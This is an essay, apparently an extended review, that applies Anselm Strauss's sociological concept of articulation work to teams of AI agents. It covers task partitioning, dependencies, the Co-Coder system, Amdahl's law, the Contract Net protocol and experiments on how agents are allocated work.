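# Articulation Work as a Model for Dividing and Recombining Tasks Among AI Agents

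## What articulation work means, and how AI agents are set to work together

Articulation work is the work of fitting interdependent tasks together, as distinct from doing the tasks themselves. The American sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea in the 1980s, largely from studies of hospitals. In the early 1990s it became a central concept of computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a research field that studies how people work together and designs computer systems to support them. More recently, some AI researchers have begun to apply it to teams of agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and acts toward a goal. Developers now often assign several agents to one job. Somebody or something then has to split the job, hand out the parts, keep them compatible and combine the results, much as hospital staff do for one another.

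### Breathing exercises after surgery

Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, took his main example from the surgical ward. Patients easily develop respiratory infections after certain operations, so nurses get them to cough up phlegm and breathe deeply at regular intervals. These exercises are not difficult, and patients can do much of the work alone. But the exercises can hurt a good deal, so the nurses have to pick a time when the pain is not at its peak, which ties the exercises to the separate job of pain relief. The nurses also need the patient's cooperation, so someone has to explain why the exercises matter and how to do them. This has to happen before the operation, because afterwards the medication often leaves the patient unable to take anything in.

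The work consists of four tasks: explain, relieve pain, cough, breathe. A hospital could perform each one competently and still end up with a sick patient if the painkiller came an hour late or the explanation came after the anaesthetic. The tasks are linked by dependencies, meaning that one part of the work needs something from another. The exercises need the pain relief to be working and the patient to have heard the explanation. Articulation work here means making sure both of those needs are met.

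These links break easily. If a busy nurse forgets the explanation, or emergency surgery leaves no time for it, the patient may later refuse to cough. The physician may misjudge the pain and prescribe too little painkiller. If nobody can persuade the patient to cough, a respiratory therapist may have to come in with a machine, which adds a third person's schedule to coordinate. The nurse who should have given the painkiller first may be with someone else. If an infection develops anyway, the physician changes the treatment plan and everybody's tasks shift again. By then the patient may distrust the staff, and somebody has to rebuild that trust too.

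Strauss used the term "articulation work" narrowly, for the specifics of putting together tasks, sequences and clusters of tasks, and larger units such as subprojects, so that work keeps flowing. He used "articulation process" for everything an organisation does, at every level, to bring the elements of a project together and keep them together. The process includes finding money and equipment, dividing the labour, matching jobs to people's motives and supervising delegated work. It also includes the ways people get one another to go along, which Strauss lists as negotiating, persuading, educating, manipulating and coercing. A nurse who delays the exercises until the painkiller takes effect is doing articulation work, while staffing the hospital and getting a physician to revise a prescription belong to the wider process.

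Strauss suggested the term "explicit articulation" for the work of people whose official job is coordination. Everyone on a project does some implicit articulation, and secretaries on research projects do a great deal of it with little credit. Hardly anyone notices it in routine work. For example, coordination may seem automatic to a team performing a standard hip replacement. Strauss argued that it rests on a long history of negotiation over equipment, procedures and training. A researcher would have to investigate to uncover that history, and the participants notice it only when something goes wrong.

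### From the hospital to computer science

Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon made articulation work central to CSCW in *Taking CSCW Seriously*, a 1992 paper that Schmidt reprinted in *Cooperative Work and Coordinative Practices* (2011). The field was young and unsure of its subject, which many of its members took to be software for small groups. Schmidt and Bannon instead drew its boundary around cooperative work, in which people depend on one another to get the work done, so that A relies on the quality and timeliness of B's work and B relies on A's. People who merely share a resource fall outside this definition. Users of a time-sharing computer, for instance, have to take turns, but each would be better off without the others.

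Workers who depend on one another must spend time and effort on arrangements that add nothing directly to the product. Schmidt and Bannon treated this as overhead that people accept because they could not do the job alone. A single worker who knew everything and could do everything would not need these arrangements, but real workplaces are made up of people with partial knowledge, different specialties and sometimes conflicting motives, in groups whose membership changes.

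The argument drew heavily on the history of office software. Designers around 1980 had built systems that ran office procedures as though clerks simply executed them. Fieldworkers such as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman found that clerks reached the result a procedure called for by solving problems and negotiating with colleagues. When staff work to rule in protest, doing exactly what the written procedures specify, the office soon stops functioning. The designers of one system, DOMINO, had modelled a procedure as a fixed exchange of messages, and after early tests they began work on a more open-ended version. Schmidt and Bannon concluded from cases like these that the key issue for CSCW was how to support people in articulating their work while they do it, which includes letting them change the plans and procedures meant to spare them that work of articulation.

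*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of scholars working with AI, attributes the concept's success to its covering work that analysts had missed. Analysts who break a job into tasks look for deliverables, and articulation has none of its own. The study also cites Schmidt and Bannon's later observation that better tools move the work of coordination elsewhere rather than remove it.

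How much articulation a job needs depends on what the workers are jointly changing. In a 1996 paper on coordination mechanisms (procedures together with the documents that carry them), Schmidt and the computer scientist Carla Simone called this the common field of work, through which the workers' actions affect one another. Their simplest case is airline booking, where the common field consists of the seats on the flights and the database that represents them. When one clerk reserves a seat, other clerks can no longer sell it, but the reservation has almost no other effect on them. Because the seats are separate, well-defined items, a lock that stops two clerks from selling the same one handles almost all the coordination, and the clerks never need to talk.

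The clerks hardly cooperate by the stricter test of 1992, since they mostly compete for a shared resource, and Schmidt and Bannon called airline booking a rudimentary form of cooperative work. A patient's treatment is also a common field, but a change of painkiller can upset the patient's fluid balance, which calls for more monitoring and takes a nurse away from other work. Both cases involve several people and one shared object, but they differ in how far the effects of a change spread. This difference matters for agents because work on a codebase can resemble airline booking, as when they fix ten independent bugs, or be more like a patient's treatment, as when one of them changes a function that the whole program calls.

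Schmidt and Simone also pointed out that articulation is recursive, meaning that arranging the work can itself need arranging. If the nurses and the therapist keep missing each other, they may hold a meeting to agree on a timetable, but then someone has to find a time that suits them all and settle who decides if they disagree. Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star had already argued that no plan or procedure can provide for every contingency, so each one creates some articulation work of its own. Appointing a coordinator, human or artificial, therefore doesn't end articulation, because the coordinator's decisions also have to fit with everyone else's.

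### The short formula and what it drops

General summaries of CSCW tend to reduce articulation work to three steps: partition the work, allocate the parts, and reintegrate the results. They usually cite Strauss and the 1992 paper by Schmidt and Bannon, which explains "articulate" with the verbs "divide, allocate, coordinate, schedule, mesh, interrelate", followed by "etc." The three steps seem to come roughly from the beginning and end of that list, and they omit the middle, which covers what happens while people are working.

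The formula also leaves out three things that mattered to Strauss: negotiation, continual adjustment and repair. In the formula, somebody allocates the parts and that settles the matter, but Strauss thought work would not proceed for long without bargaining and persuasion. The therapist's tasks also need realigning with everyone else's for as long as the therapist is on the case. Strauss held that every project can break down, and that people do articulation work throughout in the face of that possibility.

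Even the steps that the formula keeps are more complicated in the fieldwork. Strauss cites a study by Star of an artificial intelligence laboratory in the 1980s. Researchers there would carve out a problem, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it to the main project, which also changed what the main project was. The project may therefore have changed by the time a part is returned to it, partly because other parts have already been returned.

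Geoffrey Bowker and Star, in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, instead narrow the term to work done in real time to get things back on track after something unexpected, which leaves out planning. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, comes closer to the full range. Its definition includes sequencing, role assignment, hand-offs, integration and recovery from breakdowns, but not negotiation. The choice of definition affects any judgment about AI. A team of agents that splits a job and merges the results fully satisfies the short formula, but Strauss would have said that this leaves out most of articulation work.

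### Agents and the common team layouts

An agent runs a simple loop, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. The model reads the history of the job so far and chooses an action, such as a file search. The tool returns a result, the program appends both to the history, and the model reads the longer history and chooses again. The text available to the model at a given moment is its context. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only its context to work from. A context has a maximum length, which is one reason developers use teams of agents.

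Kim and colleagues define a team as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is a set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and Ω is the orchestration policy (how the system decides who does what, and when). The environment corresponds closely to Schmidt and Simone's common field of work. Most of what Strauss called articulation would have to happen through C and Ω. The agents differ from one another less than hospital staff do. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes each agent by its model, its tools and its role, a written instruction setting out its responsibilities. In that study's experiments, every member of a team runs on the same model.

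The simplest arrangement is one agent working alone. It still has to do things in a sensible order, but everything it has read and done is in a single history, so nothing is lost between workers. When there are several agents, each has its own context, and whatever one learns has to reach the others through messages or the shared environment. The agents must compress what they know into messages, which discards detail. Kim and colleagues call this loss a coordination tax.

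Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with a layout in which an orchestrator splits the task, hands the parts to subagents and collects their results. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, works this way. Its main agent writes the code and sends subagents to search a large codebase or look into separate questions, and each returns a short summary of what it found. This is explicit articulation in Strauss's sense, with one agent assigned to it. The weakness is that all information between subagents has to pass through that agent. In Anthropic's example of an automated code review, the subagent checking security finds a flaw that is relevant to another subagent's analysis of the program's architecture. The two can't communicate directly, so the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. After several such relays, important details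 have often been lost.

Many orchestrated systems fix the plan before any work starts. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a central planner turns the user's request into a graph of subtasks, with arrows showing the order they must follow. The agents then carry out the subtasks, acting only when the controller calls on them. Software built on the short formula would look like this, and the design is also close to the office systems of 1980.

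Peer agents work with little or no central coordination. They may message each other directly, take tasks from a common queue, or read and write a shared store of findings. Anthropic warns that agents working independently on the same files can make incompatible changes without either detecting the conflict. Agents that use a shared store may duplicate work, or keep responding to each other's notes and run up costs without making progress.

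In a hand-off layout, agents work in sequence, each starting from the previous agent's finished result. *SemaClaw* (2026) discusses Swarm, a teaching framework from OpenAI that coordinates agents entirely through hand-offs. The next agent does not automatically receive what the previous one worked out along the way, and if the chain breaks, there is no shared record to fall back on.

Real products mix these layouts. Developers also sometimes run several agents on a job without letting them communicate, then pool the outputs. Kim and colleagues call this an independent team. Its only coordination is allocation at the start and minimal reintegration at the end.

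### Three questions to put to the concept

Articulation work may describe what agent teams do, predict where they fail, and help developers design teams that perform better. It could easily do some of these but not others.

The easiest test of articulation work as a model is whether it can describe AI agent systems, and that test may be too easy. *Puzzles to Paradigms* uses articulation work as a category for coding AI systems for science, so the term can be applied. But Strauss thought the articulation process occurs in apparently every project, so finding it in agent systems tells us little about them in particular. A harder test is whether these systems contain the specific parts of articulation work, and negotiation is the doubtful one. A subagent that acts only on assignment has no standing to negotiate that assignment. If no one in the system can object to the plan, the system divides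 labour but lacks much of what Strauss described.

Predicting which teams will do badly is harder, and results vary widely by task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. On financial analysis, which divides well, a team under an orchestrator beat the single agent by 80.8 percent. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by between 39 and 70 percent. Developers have since replaced the models in that study with stronger ones, so the exact figures matter less than how widely they vary.

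Someone who had read Schmidt and Bannon could have guessed the direction of the result, because tight dependencies raise the overhead and a single capable worker avoids it. But *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) derives much the same expectation from computer engineering, where networks of machines have long had problems with conflicting copies of data, communication overhead and slow members that hold up the rest. Kim and colleagues' own statistical model, which makes no use of Strauss, picked the best layout for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing, though it accounted for only about 37 percent of the variation in performance. To be worth using as a predictor, articulation work has to identify failures that these other approaches miss. The most likely candidates are failures that involve meaning, where every message arrives but two agents still understand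 the job differently.

The closest evidence on design so far is suggestive and mixed. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) put agents through four experiments that social scientists had devised for people. Some agents got an ordinary persona description, while others got instructions, drawn from theories of teamwork, to keep track of their teammates and check that they understood one another. In a trading game, each agent could make one shape cheaply but received orders only for other shapes, so it had to trade with the others. With Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the theory-based instructions raised the share of trade offers that agents accepted from 37 to 67 percent, and average earnings rose slightly, from 285 to 305. The share of agents that filled all their orders stayed at a third. When the experimenters changed what agents could see of one another's progress, agents with the theory-based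 instructions earned less on average than those without them (258 against 335), and fewer filled all their orders (17 percent against 66).

These agents became more agreeable but did not reliably get more done, which is a reason not to assume that good social theory makes good instructions. The result tests articulation work only indirectly. The theories came from research on common ground (what the parties to a joint activity know, and know that they all know) and on shared mental models, and the instructions changed how the agents were to behave toward one another but not how the job was structured. A direct test would vary how the team divides the job and what its members can do if the division does not fit.

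## Splitting a task into parts

Partitioning means dividing a joint task into parts that people or agents can work on separately. Some dependencies then fall within one worker's part, and others fall between workers. A worker handles those within a part while doing the job, often without noticing them, but each dependency between workers may require a message, cause a delay or lead to a mistake. A good partition therefore leaves few troublesome dependencies between workers. It must also let several workers work at the same time, because if avoiding dependencies were the only goal, it would always be best to give the whole task to one agent.

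### Older rules for dividing work

The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967). In pooled interdependence, each part contributes to the whole without needing anything directly from the others. A bank branch, for example, can serve its customers without hearing from other branches, though all of them suffer if the bank fails. In sequential interdependence, one part's output is the next part's input, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal interdependence, each part's output is an input for the other. Thompson's example was an airline, where maintenance crews supply flight operations with aircraft that are ready to fly and get back aircraft that need servicing.

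Thompson thought pooled work needed only common rules and sequential work needed a schedule. Reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which people pass each other new information and change what they are doing as they go. Mutual adjustment takes the most effort, so Thompson expected organisations to put reciprocally dependent jobs together in one small unit before arranging the rest. By this rule, the nurse who runs the breathing exercises and whoever controls the pain relief belong in the same unit, because each has to respond to what the other has just done.

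Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities and asked which methods could manage each type. If two activities need the same resource, people can queue for it, let a manager decide or bid for it (the Contract Net protocol has programs bid for tasks). If one activity makes something another uses, the product has to be ready in time, reach the user and be usable. Agents can easily meet the first two requirements and miss the third. A file may be finished on time and saved in the right folder but contain a function that returns a list where the next agent's code needs a number.

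On this view, the effort needed to manage a dependency between parts of a task can vary. An agreed file format can replace a long exchange of messages, so the best place to divide the task depends partly on what procedures the workers already have.

The computer scientist David Parnas considered how to split a program into modules, or self-contained parts, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, makes a copy of each line for every word in it, starting at that word, and prints all the copies in alphabetical order. Most programmers would split it by processing step, with one module to read the lines, another to make the copies, another to sort them and another to print them. But nearly all of these modules depend on how the program stores lines in memory, so a programmer who changes the storage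 has to change nearly all of them.

Parnas instead began by listing the decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and hid each one in its own module. One module stores the lines, and the others get a word or a character from it without depending on how it stores them, so a change of storage affects only that module. Parnas also expected separate groups to start work sooner on this version, because they would only have to agree on simple functions rather than detailed data formats.

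Many agent teams divide work by steps in a process, the pattern that Parnas rejected. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* notes that frameworks such as MetaGPT give agents roles like planner, engineer and reviewer. If the planner revises the data format, the engineer and the reviewer both have to redo work.

Melvin Conway, a programmer, argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organisations design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication. Two modules fit together only if their designers have agreed how, so groups that never talk can't produce parts that connect. Conway described a research organisation that assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three, because the number of people determined how the work was divided, regardless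 of what the problem required.

### Six subtasks in two triangles

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a job has six subtasks, A to F, that take 10 minutes each. A, B and C all depend on one another, as do D, E and F, and one more dependency links C and D. Each dependency between subtasks assigned to different agents adds 4 minutes to the job.

| Division | Most work for any one agent | Dependencies between agents | Total time |
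|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60 min | 0 | 60 min |
| Two agents: ABC and DEF | 30 min | 1 | 34 min |
| Two agents: ABD and CEF | 30 min | 5 | 50 min |
| Six agents | 10 min | 7 | 38 min |

Both pairs split the work equally, but the second takes 16 minutes longer because its cut runs through both triangles. Comparing workloads alone would miss this difference. Six agents finish only 4 minutes after the better pair, but if each crossing occupies one agent for its 4 minutes, the six use 88 minutes of agent time and the pair uses 64. The ranking also depends on how long a crossing takes. Six agents are fastest if it takes less than 3 minutes 20 seconds, and one agent working alone is fastest if it takes more than 30 minutes.

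The example assumes that all agents work equally fast, that every crossing takes the same time and delays the whole job, and that dependencies inside one agent's part add no time. It also assumes that a single agent does not get worse as its context fills, and that someone knew all seven dependencies at the start. Finally, it ignores order by letting every subtask begin at once.

The order in which subtasks must be done can reverse the result. Suppose each subtask in a triangle has to wait for the one before it, and D has to wait for C. The six subtasks then form a single chain that takes at least 60 minutes however many agents share it, and the better pair needs 64. If F had to wait for A instead, agents could still work on the two triangles at the same time, and the pair would take 34 minutes as before.

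### Cohesion-aware partitioning

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) turns this trade-off into a procedure for teams of coding agents. Its system, Co-Coder, receives written requirements for a piece of software and must produce all the program files. A language model first writes a blueprint that lists the files the program will need, the functions and classes each file will define, and the other files each will import from. A model acting as judge scores the blueprint, and if the score is too low, the first model revises it, up to three times.

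From the blueprint, Co-Coder builds a weighted dependency graph in which each file is a point and each import is an arrow. A file's weight, w, represents the time an agent would need to write it, which Co-Coder estimates from the size of the file's interface. An arrow's weight, c, represents the overhead of passing context if different agents write the two files. Co-Coder estimates c from the names the two files share. A name counts double in the file that defines it, so an arrow weighs more when one file defines what the other uses.

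For any partition P of the files among agents, the joint cost is

T(P) = W(P) + α·C(P).

W(P) is the longest chain of work that must be done in sequence, either because one file needs another or because the same agent writes both. C(P) is the total weight of the arrows that run between agents, and α sets how heavily communication counts relative to working time. The six-subtask example uses this formula with α = 4 and every c equal to 1, but ignores order.

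A project of 24 files has more than 10^17 possible partitions, so Co-Coder approximates a good one rather than searching for the best. It starts with the hubs. If more than 40 percent of the other files depend on a file, such as a list of shared constants, Co-Coder gives that file its own group. Agents across the team will need the file wherever it goes, so adding it to a larger group would save hardly any communication and would lengthen that group's queue. Co-Coder then puts all the files that themselves depend on more than 40 percent of the others into a single integration group. These files usually tie the program together at the top level.

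Co-Coder next uses an algorithm called Infomap for community detection, the search for clusters whose members are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network. Infomap models a walker who moves at random among the remaining files, following heavy arrows more often than light ones. If the clusters are good, the walker stays in one for a long time before crossing to another. A short code can then describe the route, much as directions within one town need not keep naming the town. Infomap picks the clusters that make this description shortest, which also determines how many clusters there are.

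Clusters reduce communication, but they can leave one agent writing files one after another that several agents could have written at once. Co-Coder therefore moves a file into its own group if no other file in its cluster depends on it and it depends on only one file there, which another file in the cluster also depends on. This is worthwhile when the added communication, α·c, is less than the writing time, w.

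The agents then work from a shared task list. A file becomes ready as soon as the files it depends on are finished, and the agent that owns its group can start on it without waiting for the rest of the team. When all the files exist, a lead agent runs the project's tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for the faulty file, for up to ten rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 28 Python projects, of which 10 were small (about 3 files on average) and 18 were larger (about 12). They compared it with a single agent, a team with one agent per file, and the team mode of Claude Code, in which a lead agent coordinates other agents that message one another directly. All four started from the same kind of blueprint and ran on GPT-5 mini.

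| System | Small projects: tests passed | Time | Cost | Larger projects: tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code team | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

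Co-Coder beat the single agent on quality, speed and cost in both sets. On the larger projects, the team with one agent per file finished sooner than a single agent but cost 60 percent more, roughly in line with the six-agent row of the example. Claude Code's team was the fastest and cheapest on those projects but passed the fewest tests.

It is hard to tell how much of Co-Coder's advantage comes from the cut. Yang and colleagues compared whole systems and did not remove the steps one at a time, so the scheduling or the repair rounds may account for part of it. On the small projects, two of the ten accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over a single agent. One of those, hone, rose from 2.3 to 6 tests passed out of 7, but its six files have only one dependency among them, and keeping that dependency inside a group can hardly explain the rise.

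The larger projects fit the theory better, because their gain in tests passed tended to grow with the number of dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65). But Yang and colleagues left two projects out of that calculation because no system passed any of those projects' tests, and one of them, Flask, had more dependencies per file than any other project in the study.

### When a team beats one agent

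How much faster a team can finish than a single agent depends on how much of the work can be done at the same time. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can finish at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. For five workers, the limit is almost 3.6 times as fast if 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, but only about 1.2 times if 20 percent can.

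*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* tested the law on teams of up to five agents, using jobs of 20 small programming subtasks. In the most parallel jobs, 18 of the subtasks were independent, and in the most serial ones, 16 depended on one another. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the speedups followed the order the law predicts. The most parallel jobs ran a median of 2.19 times as fast as with one agent. The most serial ones ran 1.13 times as fast on average and used nearly six times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that users pay for.

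The experimenters then let agents choose which subtasks to do in the same jobs. The median speedup across all the jobs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. The subtasks and their dependencies hadn't changed, so dividing the jobs sensibly was not enough to make these teams worthwhile.

Kim and colleagues measured success instead of speed. They gave teams and single agents equal total budgets, so each team member had less to work with than a single agent. Of the six sets of tasks, financial analysis showed the largest gain from using a team and planning showed the largest loss. The best kind of team beat the single agent by 9.2 percent on web research and by 5.6 percent on office tasks. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on software repair, by between 2 and 15 percent, and results on command-line tasks ranged from 2 percent better to 19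 percent worse. The software repair and command-line sets had only 20 tasks each, so the smaller differences there may be due to chance. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team lowered success by 0.3 percent.

Kim and colleagues gave the finance and planning sets almost equal complexity scores, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so difficulty does not explain the contrast between them. In the finance tasks, separate agents can look into a company's filings, news and operations without needing much from one another, and an orchestrator can combine what they find. In Thompson's terms, the agents' work is close to pooled.

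The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where an agent has to craft objects in the right order. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. This is probably an example of the pattern Conway described, since the team had three agents and divided the job into three parts.

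Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This result held up best under their statistical checks. If it still holds for the stronger models of late 2026, a team with no larger budget than a single agent should be worth using for fewer existing tasks than when the study was done.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

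People often use a team so that they can put more tokens into a task. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that used about 130 billion output tokens. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per trial and concluded that dividing that many among more than three or four agents would leave each agent with too few.

The problem was whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's staff sorted the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Two versions asked for a proof that the motion always stays smooth, and two for a proof that it can break down. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. One group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, proved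 that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force, finishing about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The interdependence between the groups was pooled at first. No group needed anything from another to continue, and a single success would be enough. This let OpenAI divide the job without knowing what a proof would look like. Splitting one proof into lemmas for separate groups would have required a fairly good idea of the proof. However, assigning groups alternative approaches wastes work, because most attempts in a search like this lead nowhere.

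The groups were independent only at first. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from, which made the work sequential. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

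Agents in a group could respond to one another's messages, so their interdependence was probably at least partly reciprocal. OpenAI gives no details of how the 10,000 agents split the work among themselves. Across the whole Navier–Stokes effort, agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, which suggests that they worked mostly alone.

### Dependencies that appear only during the work

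CSCW researchers object to relying on any such plan because many dependencies appear only as people do the work, so no division made beforehand can be complete. In *Recomposition* (1998), a study of three software companies, Rebecca Grinter pointed out that requirements change during development and that some dependencies appear only when the program runs and leave little trace in the written code.

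Much of the evidence on agents can't test this objection. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* specified the dependencies in advance and acknowledged that real projects are different. The crafting failures in Minecraft don't support the objection either, because it was clear beforehand that the steps had to be done in order, and the orchestrator divided them anyway.

Co-Coder provides a better test because it divides the project before any code exists, using a model's guess about which files will import which. That guess can easily miss other dependencies. For example, two files that never import each other may both assume the same date format. Even so, the system that used this division did better than a single agent or a team with one agent per file. It therefore seems possible to get good results from a division that misses some dependencies.

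Co-Coder also lets agents that write later files see the finished interfaces of earlier ones, and its repair rounds give agents a chance to fix what the blueprint missed. Even so, the code failed about two thirds of the tests on the larger projects. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of these failures came from dependencies missing from the blueprint. Someone could find out by comparing the blueprint with the dependencies in the finished code and checking which of the missing ones caused failures.

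Parnas's rule partly answers the CSCW objection. A designer who can't foresee a particular change may still know which decisions are likely to change, and can keep each of those inside one part. Co-Coder weighs a dependency by the names that two files share, regardless of how likely the interface between them is to change. A planner could raise c for interfaces that are more likely to change, but it would first need a way to estimate that likelihood.

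The Navier–Stokes search supports the objection more directly. OpenAI included the Euler problem as one of several easier ones to try, and its staff were surprised when the agents solved it. They judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem only after this result, and then redirected agents to it. The original division was useful because it put agents on the Euler problem, but the staff themselves replaced it with a new one before the 88 hours were over.

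## Deciding which agent does what

Once a job is divided, someone has to allocate it by deciding who does each part and who answers for it. Strauss placed allocation among four "work processes" that every project depends on: keeping resources flowing, arranging the division of labour, matching tasks to workers' motivations, and supervising delegated work. He ranked supervision above the other three because supervisors oversee all of them.

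Three of the four have clear counterparts among agents. The resources are tokens, tools, access permissions and space in each agent's context window. The division of labour is the assignment of parts to agents. An orchestrator or a separate checking agent can supervise, although it can do little about a bad result except send it back, redo it or start another agent.

Motivation may not apply to agents. Strauss meant money, idealism and obligation, which draw people into a project and keep them there. A subagent takes the task it receives and will not leave for other work. Agents that check other agents' work sometimes stop after one or two tests, which might look like a lack of motivation in a person, but developers address it with stricter instructions. In agent teams, the choice of who does a task depends largely on ability and cost rather than willingness.

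Agents also differ from Strauss's workers in that developers can copy them. A hospital with one good respiratory therapist has to ration that person's time, but an orchestrator with enough budget can start a second copy of its best model. Allocation therefore matters most when agents differ in something that takes a lot of money or time to copy, such as an expensive model or a context that one agent has spent an hour building.

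### The Contract Net protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a way for machines to allocate tasks without a central controller. Its example was a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes can process signals but have no sensors, and others have sensors but little processing power, so they need to find each other.

A node with a task acts as the task's manager and sends an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline. In Smith's example, node 25 needs signal data. Only nodes with a sensor in area A may bid, and their bids must include their position and the name and type of each sensor.

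Each eligible node ranks the announcements it receives by distance to the manager, waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, and bids. Node 42, for example, offers three sensors. The manager selects a group of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends node 42 an award that names two of the three. As the contractor, node 42 does the work and sends a final report, as well as interim reports if the manager requests them. It can also split the task and announce the subtasks, becoming their manager.

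Smith called this negotiation because both sides choose. The manager chooses nodes that give a good spread of sensors, while each sensor node chooses a nearby manager. This negotiation is much more limited than the kind Strauss described. A node can decline to bid, and if the manager asks for a reason, it can reply that it is busy, ineligible or ranks the task low. It can request information it would need, but it has no message for proposing a different task. Bids are binding, so a node can refuse a task only when the manager skips the bidding and awards it directly. An orchestrator that simply assigns tasks is making direct awards, usually without giving agents the right to refuse.

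The protocol also doesn't specify how much an agent should bid. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, suggests bidding the marginal cost, which is the amount the new task would add to the cost of the agent's current tasks. Suppose a bug takes 10 minutes to fix and the code around it takes 20 minutes to read. An agent that has already read the code bids 10 and one that still has to read it bids 30, so the first agent gets the task.

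### Fixed roles, chosen roles and planned assignments

Many agent teams allocate work without bids. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent teams, distinguishes static allocation, in which developers fix the roles beforehand, from dynamic allocation, in which agents take on or change roles during the work. ChatDev, for example, gives its agents set roles in a software pipeline. AutoAgents picks agents from a pool to suit the task, and AgentVerse can start new ones as the work grows. According to the survey, fixed roles are easier to coordinate but too rigid when a task changes.

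When every agent runs on the same model, assigning a role changes an agent's instructions, tools and context but doesn't make it more skilled. Restricting its tools can still help because, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. It can therefore make sense to have one agent for customer records and another for marketing software. Dividing work by job title alone is less useful. In one experiment, Anthropic divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

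Anthropic advises giving a task to whichever agent already has the context for it, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. This is also a reason to keep agents alive between tasks. For a team moving a large codebase to a new framework, Anthropic recommends long-lived agents that each take charge of a service and learn its dependencies and tests.

Letting agents choose their own tasks can make a team slower than a single agent, as it did for the typical team in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*.

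Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how well language models assign work to others. They first gave models a table of what each agent would charge for each task and asked for the cheapest way to give every agent one task. Larger models generally did better, but some answers gave one agent two tasks, left tasks out or included a made-up lower cost. An ordinary program can solve this problem exactly with the Hungarian algorithm, so a language model is useful mainly when nobody has a reliable table of costs.

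The second experiment used CuisineWorld, a simulated kitchen where up to six cooks fetch ingredients, prepare dishes and deliver them before the orders expire. Amayuelas and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, each cook's own model chose its actions. In the second, a single model, called an orchestrator, chose every action for every cook. In the third, a strong model wrote a plan and revised it only when a dish arrived, left or was finished, while cheaper models chose the cooks' actions. The results below are for six cooks.

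| Arrangement | Model in charge | Cooks' model | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | none | Llama 70B | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |
| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | none | 40 | $15.80 | 2.5 |
| Orchestrator | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Planner | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 42 | $15.00 | 2.8 |
| Planner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 70B | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |

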